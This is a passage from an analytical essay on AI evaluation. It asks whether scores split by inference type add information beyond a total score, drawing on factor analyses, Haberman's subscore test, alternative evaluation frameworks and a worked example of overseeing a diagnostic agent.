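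The factor also seemed to weaken. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, for example in code or long reasoning, after a period when they were all building larger versions of much the same model.

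The correlations may have fallen simply because scores rose. The average went from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ. When true differences shrink, random error makes up more of the variation, and correlations fall even if the abilities are as closely linked as before. Seven models per period is also a very small sample. For the period after September 2024, Krakauer had only four models with scores on a set of four benchmarks. The first component explained 64 per cent of the variance, but with four models it has to explain at least a third, whatever the scores. No second component passed the test against random data in any period where the test was possible.

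Krakauer also removed the first component and found that MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, while most other pairs correlated negatively. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the first component is almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For this reason alone, five benchmarks with equal leftover variation would correlate at −0.25 on average, and the reported average is −0.24.

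The two positive pairs may be meaningful, but they don't match inference types. GSM8K and MATH both ask for answers that follow from the facts given, yet they fall into different pairs. Difficulty is a more likely explanation, since GSM8K is school arithmetic and MATH has competition problems.

### Model size

Another possibility is that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Kearns (2025) argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

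Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on it (R² = 0.47). Kearns then ran a second analysis that included model size and rescaled the scores to give more weight to differences near the top and bottom, so that a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counted for more than one from 50 to 55. This analysis found three factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was largely a proxy for size.

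The thesis's own results suggest that the separate factors came mostly from the rescaling. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three main factors carried 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost exactly the same as with size included. Removing the effect of size from the original scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the general factor, but not most of it. The three factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor may still underlie them.

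Evaluating Boolean expressions loaded most strongly on the first factor. Spotting formal fallacies loaded mainly on the second, along with judging causes and recognising sarcasm. Tracking objects as people swap them loaded on the third. The Boolean, fallacy and object-tracking tasks are all deductive, so even an analysis that found several abilities didn't find deduction among them.

### Haberman's test

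Some subscores can be useful even when there is a strong general factor. Exam boards also have to decide whether to report subscores when candidates ask for separate marks in, say, reading and mathematics. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, give two reasons not to report a subscore, which are that it's too unreliable or that it adds no information to the total.

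Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to check both at once. It tests whether the observed subscore or the total score gives a better estimate of a candidate's true subscore, which is the average the candidate would get over an endless supply of similar items. The total can serve as an estimate because someone with a high total probably has a high true subscore as well.

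Statisticians measure the accuracy of each estimate as

accuracy = 1 − (average squared error / variance of true subscores)

Guessing that everyone is average has an accuracy of 0, and a perfect estimate has an accuracy of 1. For the best estimate from the observed subscore, the accuracy equals the subscore's reliability, which is the share of the variation in observed subscores that comes from true differences. For the best estimate from the total, it is

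(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

*Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) gives the rule that a subscore has added value if its reliability is larger than the second figure.

Suppose an abductive subscore has a reliability of 0.80, the total has a reliability of 0.95, and their true scores correlate at 0.95. The total predicts the true abductive subscore with an accuracy of 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the subscore itself, so an evaluator shouldn't report the subscore. If the true scores correlate at only 0.80, the total's accuracy falls to 0.80² × 0.95 = 0.61, and the subscore is worth reporting. The two are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.92.

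If true abductive subscores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed subscore is typically off by 4.5 points, and the total by 3.8 in the first case and 6.3 in the second. An evaluator who has both scores can usually reduce the error further by combining them, which is the idea behind Fogliato and Akpinar's method for small groups of items.

Haberman's test makes it possible to ask what a general factor with 75 per cent of the variation implies. Suppose ten benchmarks all have the same loading, so that every pair correlates at 0.75, and each has a reliability of ρ. The average of all ten then predicts the true score on any one of them with an accuracy of

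(ρ + 9 × 0.75)² / (10ρ × (1 + 9 × 0.75))

This comes to 0.84 if the reliability is 0.90 and 0.92 if it is 0.80. Each benchmark is worth reporting separately in the first case and none is in the second, with the dividing line at a reliability of about 0.87. So with the same general factor, there can be ten useful scores or only one, depending on how precise the scores are.

The median reliability in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.97, well above that line. But reliability depends on the models as well as the test. If models score around 80 per cent on 100 abductive items, the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 400 / (400 + 16), or 0.96. Among a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, it's 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. Raising that to 0.92 would take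 about 2,000 items.

A subscore can be highly reliable and still add little if it duplicates another. In the same study, knowledge scores for ethics and law, for health, and for miscellaneous subjects correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so there was very little reason to report all three. GSM8K and HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, correlated at only 0.58. The objection depends on whether deduction and abduction scores correlate as closely as the three knowledge scores or as weakly as GSM8K and HellaSwag, and an analysis of general benchmarks can't show that.

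### Inductive and deductive ability in people

Researchers have looked for this separation in people, though mostly for deduction and induction. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) found that scores on several kinds of deductive problem all correlated and formed a single factor, which correlated with g. This is evidence that deduction is one ability in people, but it doesn't show that deduction is distinct from induction.

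John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies did seem to separate types of inference. It identified three kinds of fluid reasoning: sequential (mostly deductive), inductive and quantitative. Lakin and Gambrell, in *Distinguishing Verbal, Quantitative, and Nonverbal Facets of Fluid Intelligence in Young Students*, report that Oliver Wilhelm challenged this in 2005. He argued that the three factors may instead reflect content, with one for words, one for figures and one for numbers. Lakin and Gambrell consider this consistent with the tests that typically defined Carroll's factors. If the deductive tests mostly use sentences and the inductive tests mostly use shapes, someone who is better with words will look better at deduction.

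Lakin and Gambrell studied 18,153 American children in kindergarten through second grade, using nine short tests. Three were analogy tests, one with everyday objects, one with numbers and one with abstract figures. The researchers fitted a model with a general factor and three content factors, and found good evidence of separate verbal and quantitative abilities. So tests that demand the same type of inference can measure separate abilities when their content differs. Because the model had no factors for inference type, the study can't show whether tests of different types would also measure separate abilities when their content is the same.

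The correlated training gains in Zhu and colleagues' study were hard to interpret for the same reason.

Experimental psychologists have asked people to judge the same arguments in two ways. Under deduction instructions, participants say whether a conclusion must be true, and under induction instructions, whether it's plausible. According to some theories, the two judgments come from different mental processes. In *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018) tested a large set of one-process and two-process models against three sets of data. They could reject almost all the models, including every one with two dimensions. The only testable model that fitted all three datasets had one dimension of argument strength and a separate threshold for each judgment.

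If people rate every argument's strength from 0 to 10 and call it plausible above 5 and valid above 8, they will call an argument rated 6 plausible but not valid, even though they assessed it only once. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, reached the same one-process conclusion from three further experiments. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, found that much of the evidence for two processes disappears under more realistic assumptions.

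This is good evidence against a sharp mental divide between induction and deduction, at least when people judge arguments that someone else has written. But it doesn't cover finding a rule, proposing an explanation or mapping one case onto another. The evidence is also about how people reach their answers, while a subscore records only whether the answers were right.

Separate scores could be useful even for a system that judges every argument on a single scale of strength. Suppose a model ranks arguments perfectly by strength but sets its threshold for calling them valid too low. It would do well when asked what is plausible and badly when asked what must be true. A total score would make it look like a mediocre reasoner, while two subscores would point to the misplaced threshold, which may be much easier to fix than a general weakness in reasoning.

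### What correlations between models leave out

The factor-analytic studies of language models are limited as evidence about inference types, because factor analysis can only find differences that show up between benchmarks, and nobody built these benchmarks to isolate types of inference. Suppose one model gets 90 per cent of deductive items and 50 per cent of abductive items right, and another does the reverse. If every benchmark contains equal numbers of both, each model scores 70 per cent on every benchmark, and the analysis would not detect their opposite strengths.

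The choice of models matters just as much. In Zhu and colleagues' results, deductive and abductive scores correlate at 0.94 across five existing models, ranging from the old Qwen2.5-32B to GPT-5.4. Across the seven models tested on LogiEval, the correlation is −0.58, and five of the six pairs of inference types correlate negatively. Seven models are too few to establish even the direction of the correlation (the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.93 to 0.31), and LogiEval's published tables contradict one another. Still, the contrast is easy to explain by how much the models in each group differ in general ability. Zhu and colleagues' group mixes weak models with strong ones, so these differences dominate the scores. The LogiEval models all have published totals within 3 points of one another, so a model that is ahead on one type has to be behind on another.

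The relevant group of models depends on the decision. A general factor across thousands of models helps predict that a new, much stronger model will be better at most things. A company choosing between three leading models has already excluded the weak ones, and with them most of the variation that the factor describes. The remaining differences are more likely to be specific to particular tasks, but they are also smaller, so the company needs many more test items to measure them.

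Correlations also ignore differences that every model shares. Suppose every model scores the same 30 points lower on abduction than on deduction. The two scores correlate perfectly, one factor explains all the variation, and an abductive subscore can't pass Haberman's test. Yet anyone relying on a model's diagnoses would want to know that it gets 50 per cent of them right, not 80. Evaluators could measure this gap once and then calculate every later model's subscores from its total. That calculation would fail for an unusual model, such as the copy of Llama-3.1-8B that Cao and colleagues trained on number sequences, which got 78 per cent of inductive items right and 2.3 per cent of abductive ones.

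Haberman's test determines which score better estimates where a candidate stands among other candidates. Someone overseeing a single system needs to know how often its explanations are right, not how it ranks, and can estimate this by testing it. If the system gets half of 400 independent abductive items right, the 95 per cent interval is about ±5 points, regardless of how other models perform. The total score might predict the same figure, but only if someone has already studied how the two scores are related in similar systems.

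None of this shows that the types of inference draw on separate abilities. A direct test would need items of all four types on each of several subjects, in one format, and a few dozen models of similar age. Researchers could then fit a general factor, a factor for each type and a factor for each subject, much as Lakin and Gambrell did for content alone. If the type factors explained almost no variation once the subject factors were included, Wilhelm's explanation would hold for language models too, and evaluators would learn more from scores by subject.

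## Other ways to divide an evaluation

Subject is only one alternative to inference type for dividing an evaluation. The second half of premise 5 is that scores by inference type provide information that the alternatives don't. Even if a single total score isn't enough, an evaluator who can report four or five subscores might do better to divide the items by subject, length or something else.

### Four criteria

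A good division meets four criteria:

- Reliable labels: people who sort the items independently mostly put them in the same groups.
- Persistence: if a model does worse on one group than another, it does so again on new items, including items from other datasets.
- Prediction: the subscores help to forecast how the model will do on unseen tasks, beyond what the total already tells.
- Use: somebody would decide differently on seeing the subscores.

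Inference type has a mixed record on the first three, so a rival division doesn't have to be very good to beat it. Few studies report how well labellers agree on it. Abduction was weakest in most of the matched comparisons, but deduction was weakest in LogiEval. As for prediction, Leelawat and Griffin's ratings of inference type didn't predict where models would do better or worse than people over a whole detective case, and Cao and colleagues found that training on abductive puzzles had no consistent effect on how models did on abductive stories.

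### Cognitive faculties

One alternative is to divide an evaluation by mental faculties borrowed from psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework of ten faculties for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

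One proposal divides an evaluation by faculty and lists deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mathematical reasoning under the reasoning faculty. But it gives a system only one score per faculty, which combines the results for all five types. Suppose a system outperforms 90 per cent of people on four of the types but only 20 per cent on abduction. If the evaluator averages these figures, the system's reasoning score is 76, which looks like a strength.

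The framework also divides the types of inference among several faculties. Fluid reasoning, which Burnell and colleagues describe as a mix of deduction, induction and abduction, belongs to problem solving, as does generating scientific hypotheses. Forming concepts from examples belongs to learning. An evaluator could therefore classify an ARC puzzle under any of three faculties, so labels by faculty may be no more reliable than labels by inference type.

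Their scoring method could still help anyone who reports scores by type. They compare each system with a large sample of adults who take the same tests, and the score is the percentage of people it outperforms. If the median person gets 70 per cent of the deductive items right and 45 per cent of the abductive ones, a system with the same marks is at the 50th percentile on both. The 25-point gap then reflects how hard the items are for people, not a weakness peculiar to the system. However, a percentile doesn't show how often the system is right, so an overseer would also need the raw score.

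Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. For example, they expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, but they present this as theory. They also advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the work it will do.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give inference types even less room. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of human test scores, and made each worth 10 per cent of a total "AGI score". One of the ten is on-the-spot reasoning:

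| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The framework has no entry for abduction or analogy. Its closest entry to generating hypotheses is "alternative solution fluency", which means thinking of several solutions to a practical problem. The framework lists this under memory retrieval.

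Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible choices and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. GPT-4's total was 27 per cent and GPT-5's was 57. They point out that a system with a total of 90 per cent could still have no long-term memory. One of the ten scores can hide a similar gap. A system with full marks for induction, theory of mind and planning, but none for deduction, would still get 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning.

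The theory's evidence comes from people, and abilities that are separate in people may not be separate in language models. Ilić and Gignac looked for a separate fluid reasoning factor in 591 models and didn't find one. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave much of the grading to whoever applies their framework, and expect scores to vary from person to person. The framework is better for finding large gaps between AI systems and people, which is its purpose, than for choosing between two models that reason about equally well.

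### Graded demands

An evaluator can rate how much each item demands of several abilities instead of sorting items into groups. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". ADeLe has 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, using written instructions with three example items for each level.

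A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. To find the ability of Llama-3.1-405B in natural science, Zhou and colleagues took the 3,785 items on which no other demand was higher than the natural science demand. They fitted a curve to the share of right answers at each level, and it crossed 50 per cent at level 4.3. The model's accuracy on these items was 62 per cent. If the benchmark had contained 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's accuracy would have dropped below 40 per cent, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The mix of easy and hard items therefore affects a model's ability much less than its average accuracy.

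The method separates closely related abilities less well. An item at level 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards both scales, so a model that fails it because of the logic also gets a lower score for natural science.

The labels did well on the first criterion. Five people rated a sample of items, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings that vary as much as random ones. The five then settled on consensus ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. The agreement index is more lenient than kappa, though. If nearly every item is at level 0 on some scale, raters can agree almost perfectly without being able to tell the higher levels apart.

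ADeLe's scales don't match the four types of inference. The logical reasoning scale, which covers applying rules to premises, is close to deduction. Induction and analogy share a scale with learning and abstraction, and abduction has no scale. The combined scale is also the least distinct of the 18, since it belongs to the only two pairs that correlate above 0.8. It also correlates strongly with the logical reasoning scale, so items in existing benchmarks that demand a lot of induction or analogy usually demand a lot of deduction too.

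ADeLe has better evidence on prediction than any other division discussed here. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would answer the item correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared the program with two others that made predictions from the text of the question.

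| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On new benchmarks, the demand ratings had an AUROC of 0.75, and the other two methods fell much further. Moving from new tasks to new benchmarks lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for ordinary models. The larger drop for reasoning models is a limitation because most leading models now reason at length.

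The results don't show which scales made the predictions accurate. The program was also given a rating of how easy each item was to guess, and Zhou and colleagues expected guessing, unfamiliarity and length to account for much of the predictable variation. They found that six well-chosen ratings predicted almost as well as the full set. Several of the cognitive scales could therefore add nothing, even though the 19 numbers together predict well.

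*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* still presents the original set of 18 scales as current. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that its predictions are about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were right, because the preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks.

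Microsoft also reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 per cent on another, because the second is more demanding. This gap of more than 75 points is far bigger than the usual gap between deduction and abduction. Scores by inference type would therefore be much more informative if reported with a measure of difficulty, such as the reasoning depth and environment complexity that Zhu and colleagues varied.

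### Subject and length

Subject is the easiest division to label, since a question from a chemistry exam is about chemistry. It's also easy to use, because a hospital or law firm can look at the scores for its own field.

Zhou and colleagues' results support a broader division, between knowledge and reasoning, because the two respond to different changes in how developers build a model. Models' abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on their size. Training a model to write a long chain of thought did more for logic, for mathematics and for the scale that combines induction with analogy. But logic improved together with induction and analogy, so these results don't support dividing reasoning further by type of inference.

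A subject label can still hide what makes an item hard. Of the 18 demands that Zhou and colleagues rated, social science knowledge was the worst at separating items that models got right from items they got wrong. Test names can also mislead. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on nearly every ability they rated. LogiEval draws on the same exam, so its deductive score may partly reflect reading and general knowledge.

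An advantage of dividing tasks by length is that evaluators can measure it by timing people who know how to do them. Zhou and colleagues base their length scale on the logarithm of that time. They treat length as separate from ability because anyone can make a test harder by lengthening it. For example, ten easy additions scored as one question, with credit only if all are right, require no harder mathematics than a single addition, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake.

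This can produce a false difference between inference types. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, whatever the type of inference, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is

0.97ⁿ

If a model has a 97 per cent chance of getting each step right and can't correct its mistakes, it would get a ten-step deduction right 74 per cent of the time and a two-step abductive item right 94 per cent of the time. The model would look 20 points worse at deduction, though it's equally good at both. In real tasks a model can notice and correct mistakes, so the effect of length is usually harder to calculate.

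There is some evidence that length predicts failure better than inference type does. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did worse relative to people as the detective cases got longer. But length is hard to isolate in ordinary benchmarks because the items that take longest also tend to rate highly on the other scales.

### Perception and reasoning

A system that misreads a picture will get the question wrong however well it reasons. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Both need very little inference once the solver has seen the picture correctly.

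Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. That figure depends on how many of the questions involve pictures, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the share may be different in ordinary use. A more informative result is that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. If the visual mistakes had mainly been mistakes of inference, longer reasoning should have helped more with them.

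Their design is also a good test of persistence. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a family counted only if the model was consistently right. Chance explains part of that drop, since a model that errs at random on 3 per cent of its answers will get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. An evaluator could write families of deductive and abductive items in the same way, to see whether a gap between them persists across small changes in wording.

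Another way to separate perception from reasoning is to label mistakes instead of questions. *StateSight* (2026) tests how well models work out spatial arrangements from images. For a sample of items, the researchers asked the models to write out how they got their answers, then classified the errors. The most common error was misperceiving the image or reconstructing it wrongly, followed by taking a wrong approach to the reasoning. Some answers contained more than one kind of error, the same problem that made Beesetty's counts depend on the order of the checks.

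An evaluator can avoid having to classify errors by presenting each item twice, once as a picture and once as an accurate description in words. If a model solves the description but not the picture, its inference was probably adequate. Developers can use the result to decide whether to work on vision or reasoning, and a company that handles only text can ignore the visual scores.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

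Models can now find proofs that a computer checks line by line, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. They are much worse at judging research that nobody has carried out yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, chose correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the 95 per cent interval around the model's score runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

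Models may appear strong at deduction and weak at the other types of inference because the two tasks also differ in whether anyone can check the answer. A proof checker can verify that a proof is valid, but there is no comparable check for a research proposal until somebody runs the experiments. Baig and colleagues describe evaluating research ideas as a "hard-to-verify" task.

Checkability could matter at three points. During training, a developer can reward a model automatically for millions of answers if a program can mark them, whereas expert opinions are slow and expensive to collect. While working, a model can test its own attempts and discard the bad ones. When the evaluator marks the answers, an unreliable key lowers a good model's score. Suppose a model chooses the better of two options 90 per cent of the time, but the key is right only 80 per cent of the time and its errors are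 unrelated to the model's. The two will agree on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the items, so the model scores 74 per cent instead of 90. Baig and colleagues reduced this problem by having their researchers discuss disagreements and by keeping only labels in which the researchers had strong confidence. Even so, the score measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred project would have worked.

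A second test of research judgement gave a very different result. *TasteVal* (2026), from P-Zero Research, has eight open-ended AI research tasks scored on measured results. The solver designs an experiment, sees what happens and decides what to try next. The score compares the computing time a model and a human expert need to reach the same result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

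Interpreting a surprising result and deciding what to test next takes a lot of abduction, so *TasteVal* is hard to reconcile with a general weakness in abduction. It doesn't prove that checkability makes the difference, because it also used a different model and let the solver learn from each experiment, while TASTE requires a single verdict. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is closer to TASTE. Experts compared AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation, which experts can judge from the text. They fell furthest behind in expected success, which experts can only predict until someone tests the idea.

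Checkability can't explain some gaps between inference types. In the syllogism study and UniADILR, every item had a fixed answer that a program could mark, and the models had no way to test their attempts at any item, but they still scored lowest on abduction. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so checkability may explain more of the differences in newer models, which have had far more training on answers that programs can mark.

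Checkable and uncheckable tasks exist for every type of inference:

| Type | A program or test can settle it | People have to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Is this formal proof valid? | Do these clauses oblige the tenant to pay? |
| Induction | What rule changes these lists of numbers? | What do these five failed companies have in common? |
| Abduction | Which fault did the tester plant in this server? | Why did this ancient city decline? |
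| Analogy | If xlk becomes xlw in an invented alphabet, what does wbf become? | Does this earlier court ruling cover the new case? |

Comparing proofs with research proposals means comparing the top left cell of this table with a cell on the right. A fair comparison of inference types stays within one column. To measure the effect of checking, an evaluator can keep the items the same and change only what the solver may do. In one condition, the model has to name the planted fault from the logs alone. In the other, it can try a repair and see whether the server recovers. The evaluator can test deduction the same way, with and without a proof checker. If the gap between deduction and abduction largely disappears when both have a check, anyone who wants better diagnoses should first look for ways to test them.

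Labelling items by checkability is fairly easy when a program can mark the answer or when only opinion is available, and harder in between. A medical diagnosis may be checkable, but only by a biopsy or by waiting a year. The label therefore has to specify who can check the answer, when, and with what resources.

### Crossing the divisions

An evaluator can use several divisions at once, because each item can have several labels. For example, a question about a planted server fault might require abductive inference, concern computing, take an expert ten minutes, consist only of text and have a checkable answer.

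A separate score for every combination would need too many items. Four types of inference, five subjects, three lengths, pictures or text, and checkable or uncheckable answers make 240 combinations. At 100 items each, the test would have 24,000. A statistical model needs far fewer if it treats each label as raising or lowering the chance of success by its own amount:

log-odds of a right answer = ability + type + subject + length + pictures + checkability

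The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. This version has 12 numbers to estimate instead of 240. It assumes that a long task lowers a model's log-odds as much in deduction as in abduction. An evaluator who doubts this can add a term that lets the effect of length differ by type of inference.

If the estimated effect of inference type is close to zero after controlling for the other labels, the differences between the raw subscores came from subject, length, pictures or checkability. This calculation works only if the labels vary independently. If all the deductive items in a test are checkable and none of the abductive ones are, no analysis can separate the effects of type and checkability, so the evaluator has to write items for the missing combinations.

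ADeLe is open to new scales from other researchers, so it could also be used to test whether inference type improves prediction. Someone could split induction from analogy, add a scale for abduction, rate the items again and see whether the AUROC on new benchmarks rises above 0.75. If it didn't, inference type would add nothing to the forecast from the existing scales. The test would need more abductive items than ADeLe has now. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists only 14 of the more than 16,000 items under "diagnosis", all from a benchmark of medical calculations.

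## Overseeing agents that mix types of inference

Premise 6 is that someone would decide differently if they saw separate scores. When an AI agent does whole jobs, that person is most likely its overseer, who chooses which agent to use, what it may do without asking, and which parts of its work to check. Scores by inference type could help with these choices if mistakes in different types of inference are discovered at different times and need different checks.

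### One incident, step by step

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop's twelve payment servers. At 14:00, payments start timing out. The agent finds that all the servers received new payment software at 13:30, and proposes that this software is gradually using up their memory. This step is abduction. A slow connection to the bank would explain the timeouts equally well, so the agent's explanation could fit the evidence and still be wrong. An engineer who knows that the bank had trouble that morning could catch such a mistake immediately. Otherwise, it would go unnoticed until a test distinguished the two causes.

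The agent then derives a test. If the new software is at fault, a server rolled back to the old version should recover while the others keep failing. This prediction is a deduction, so anyone with the agent's premises can check it before the agent touches a server. If the agent had instead predicted that restarting a server wouldn't help, a reviewer could spot the error without access to the servers, because a restart clears the memory and so should help for a while.

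If nobody spots a faulty test, its result can mislead the agent. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in cloud systems, describes how an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port may mistake the resulting failure for a symptom of the outage and use it to support a wrong diagnosis.

In the payment incident, the agent puts the old software back on three servers. All three recover, and it concludes by induction that the other nine will too. But the three might share a building, while the other nine use a different link to the bank. If so, the mistake shows up as soon as the agent reaches the next servers. The company can limit the damage by having the agent change one or two servers at a time and stop if one doesn't recover.

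The old software has a security hole, so the shop can't keep it for long. The agent finds that the search service once had a similar memory problem, which engineers handled by restarting its servers every night. By analogy, it reinstalls the new payment software and schedules the same restarts. A search server loses nothing important when it restarts, but a payment server may be halfway through charging a customer. The timeouts stop, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an accountant finds missing payments weeks later. Someone who knows both systems could catch it beforehand.

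An overseer with time for only one check would want to know how often each step goes wrong and how much damage a mistake there would do. A rare mistake that loses payments may deserve a check more than a common one that wastes ten minutes.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two hypothetical agents do jobs that have three steps. Agent A is weak at proposing causes, and agent B is weak at deriving tests. If the steps are independent, an agent's chance of finishing a job is the product of its chances of completing each step.

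| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the right cause | 65% | 95% |
| Derives a valid test | 95% | 65% |
| Generalises correctly | 95% | 95% |
| Finishes the job alone | 59% | 59% |
| Finishes with a checker for derivations | 61% | 87% |
| Finishes with a reviewer for causes | 74% | 60% |

The checker repairs 90 per cent of faulty derivations. This raises B's success at that step from 65 to 96.5 per cent, so B finishes 87 per cent of its jobs (0.95 × 0.965 × 0.95). A gains only 2 points because nearly all its derivations were already valid. The reviewer corrects half of the wrong causes, which helps A much more than B.

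An overseer who knew only that each agent finishes 59 per cent of jobs on its own would have no reason to prefer either. But the overseer could test both agents with the checker in place. A hundred jobs each would be enough, since the 95 per cent interval around the 26-point difference would be about ±12 points. Separate scores are more useful before anyone has built the checker, or when there are many combinations to try, since ten agents and four possible checks would need 40 end-to-end tests.

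### When the steps affect one another

Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a difficult incident makes every step harder. If an agent's mistakes fall in the same jobs as much as possible, both agents finish 65 per cent of jobs without the checker. If no job contains more than one mistake, both finish 55 per cent. With the checker, A finishes between about 60 and 65 per cent and B between about 87 and 92 per cent, so the checker still helps B far more.

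A flawed early stage can also bias everything after it until the agent redoes the work from the corrected stage. *STAR* (2026), a system for repairing the work of diagnosis agents, addresses this problem. Suppose the checker corrects B's tests only after B has drawn its conclusions, and B keeps the old conclusion half the time. The checker then rescues 45 per cent of faulty derivations instead of 90, and B finishes only 73 per cent of its jobs. The checker should therefore run before the agent acts on the test.

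Recovery changes the comparison more. Suppose a valid test always exposes a wrong cause, and the agent then gets one more attempt with the same chance of success. Without the checker, A now finishes 78 per cent of jobs and B 61, because A's good tests expose its bad guesses. With the checker, A finishes 83 per cent and B 91, so B's lead shrinks from 26 points to 8. If A gives up a refuted cause only one time in three, it finishes 65 per cent without the checker.

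*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) provides some evidence on how mistakes build up. The suite has 27 families of puzzles and simulated experiments, in which an agent runs experiments on a limited budget and a program checks its answer. Some are campaigns, where later answers depend on earlier ones. In the campaigns it completed, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast model, got the first stage right 81 to 85 per cent of the time. In five-stage campaigns, it got the last stage right only 49 per cent of the time.

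It got all five stages right in 107 of 310 campaigns, or 35 per cent. If the stages had been independent and the middle three no easier than the first, that figure would have been at most 26 per cent (0.85⁴ × 0.49). Mistakes therefore tend to cluster in the same campaigns, so multiplying the scores for separate stages underestimates success. About half of the failed campaigns (103 of 203) first went wrong in the first two stages, which suggests checking those stages most carefully.

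### Results by task family

Lorup reports results by family and difficulty but doesn't group the families by inference type. They could be grouped by what the solver has to find. In rule induction and hidden law, the solver has to find a general rule. In circuit fault and mechanism discrimination, it has to find what produced a set of readings. In group testing, it has to find which samples are contaminated, which it can do by elimination. The table shows the percentage of problems Flash solved.

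| Family | Hard single question | Three-stage campaign | Campaign of eight or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule induction | 8 | 62 | 22 |
| Hidden law | 46 | 92 | 17 |
| Circuit fault | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanism discrimination | 62 | 79 | 56 |
| Group testing | 92 | 100 | 6 |

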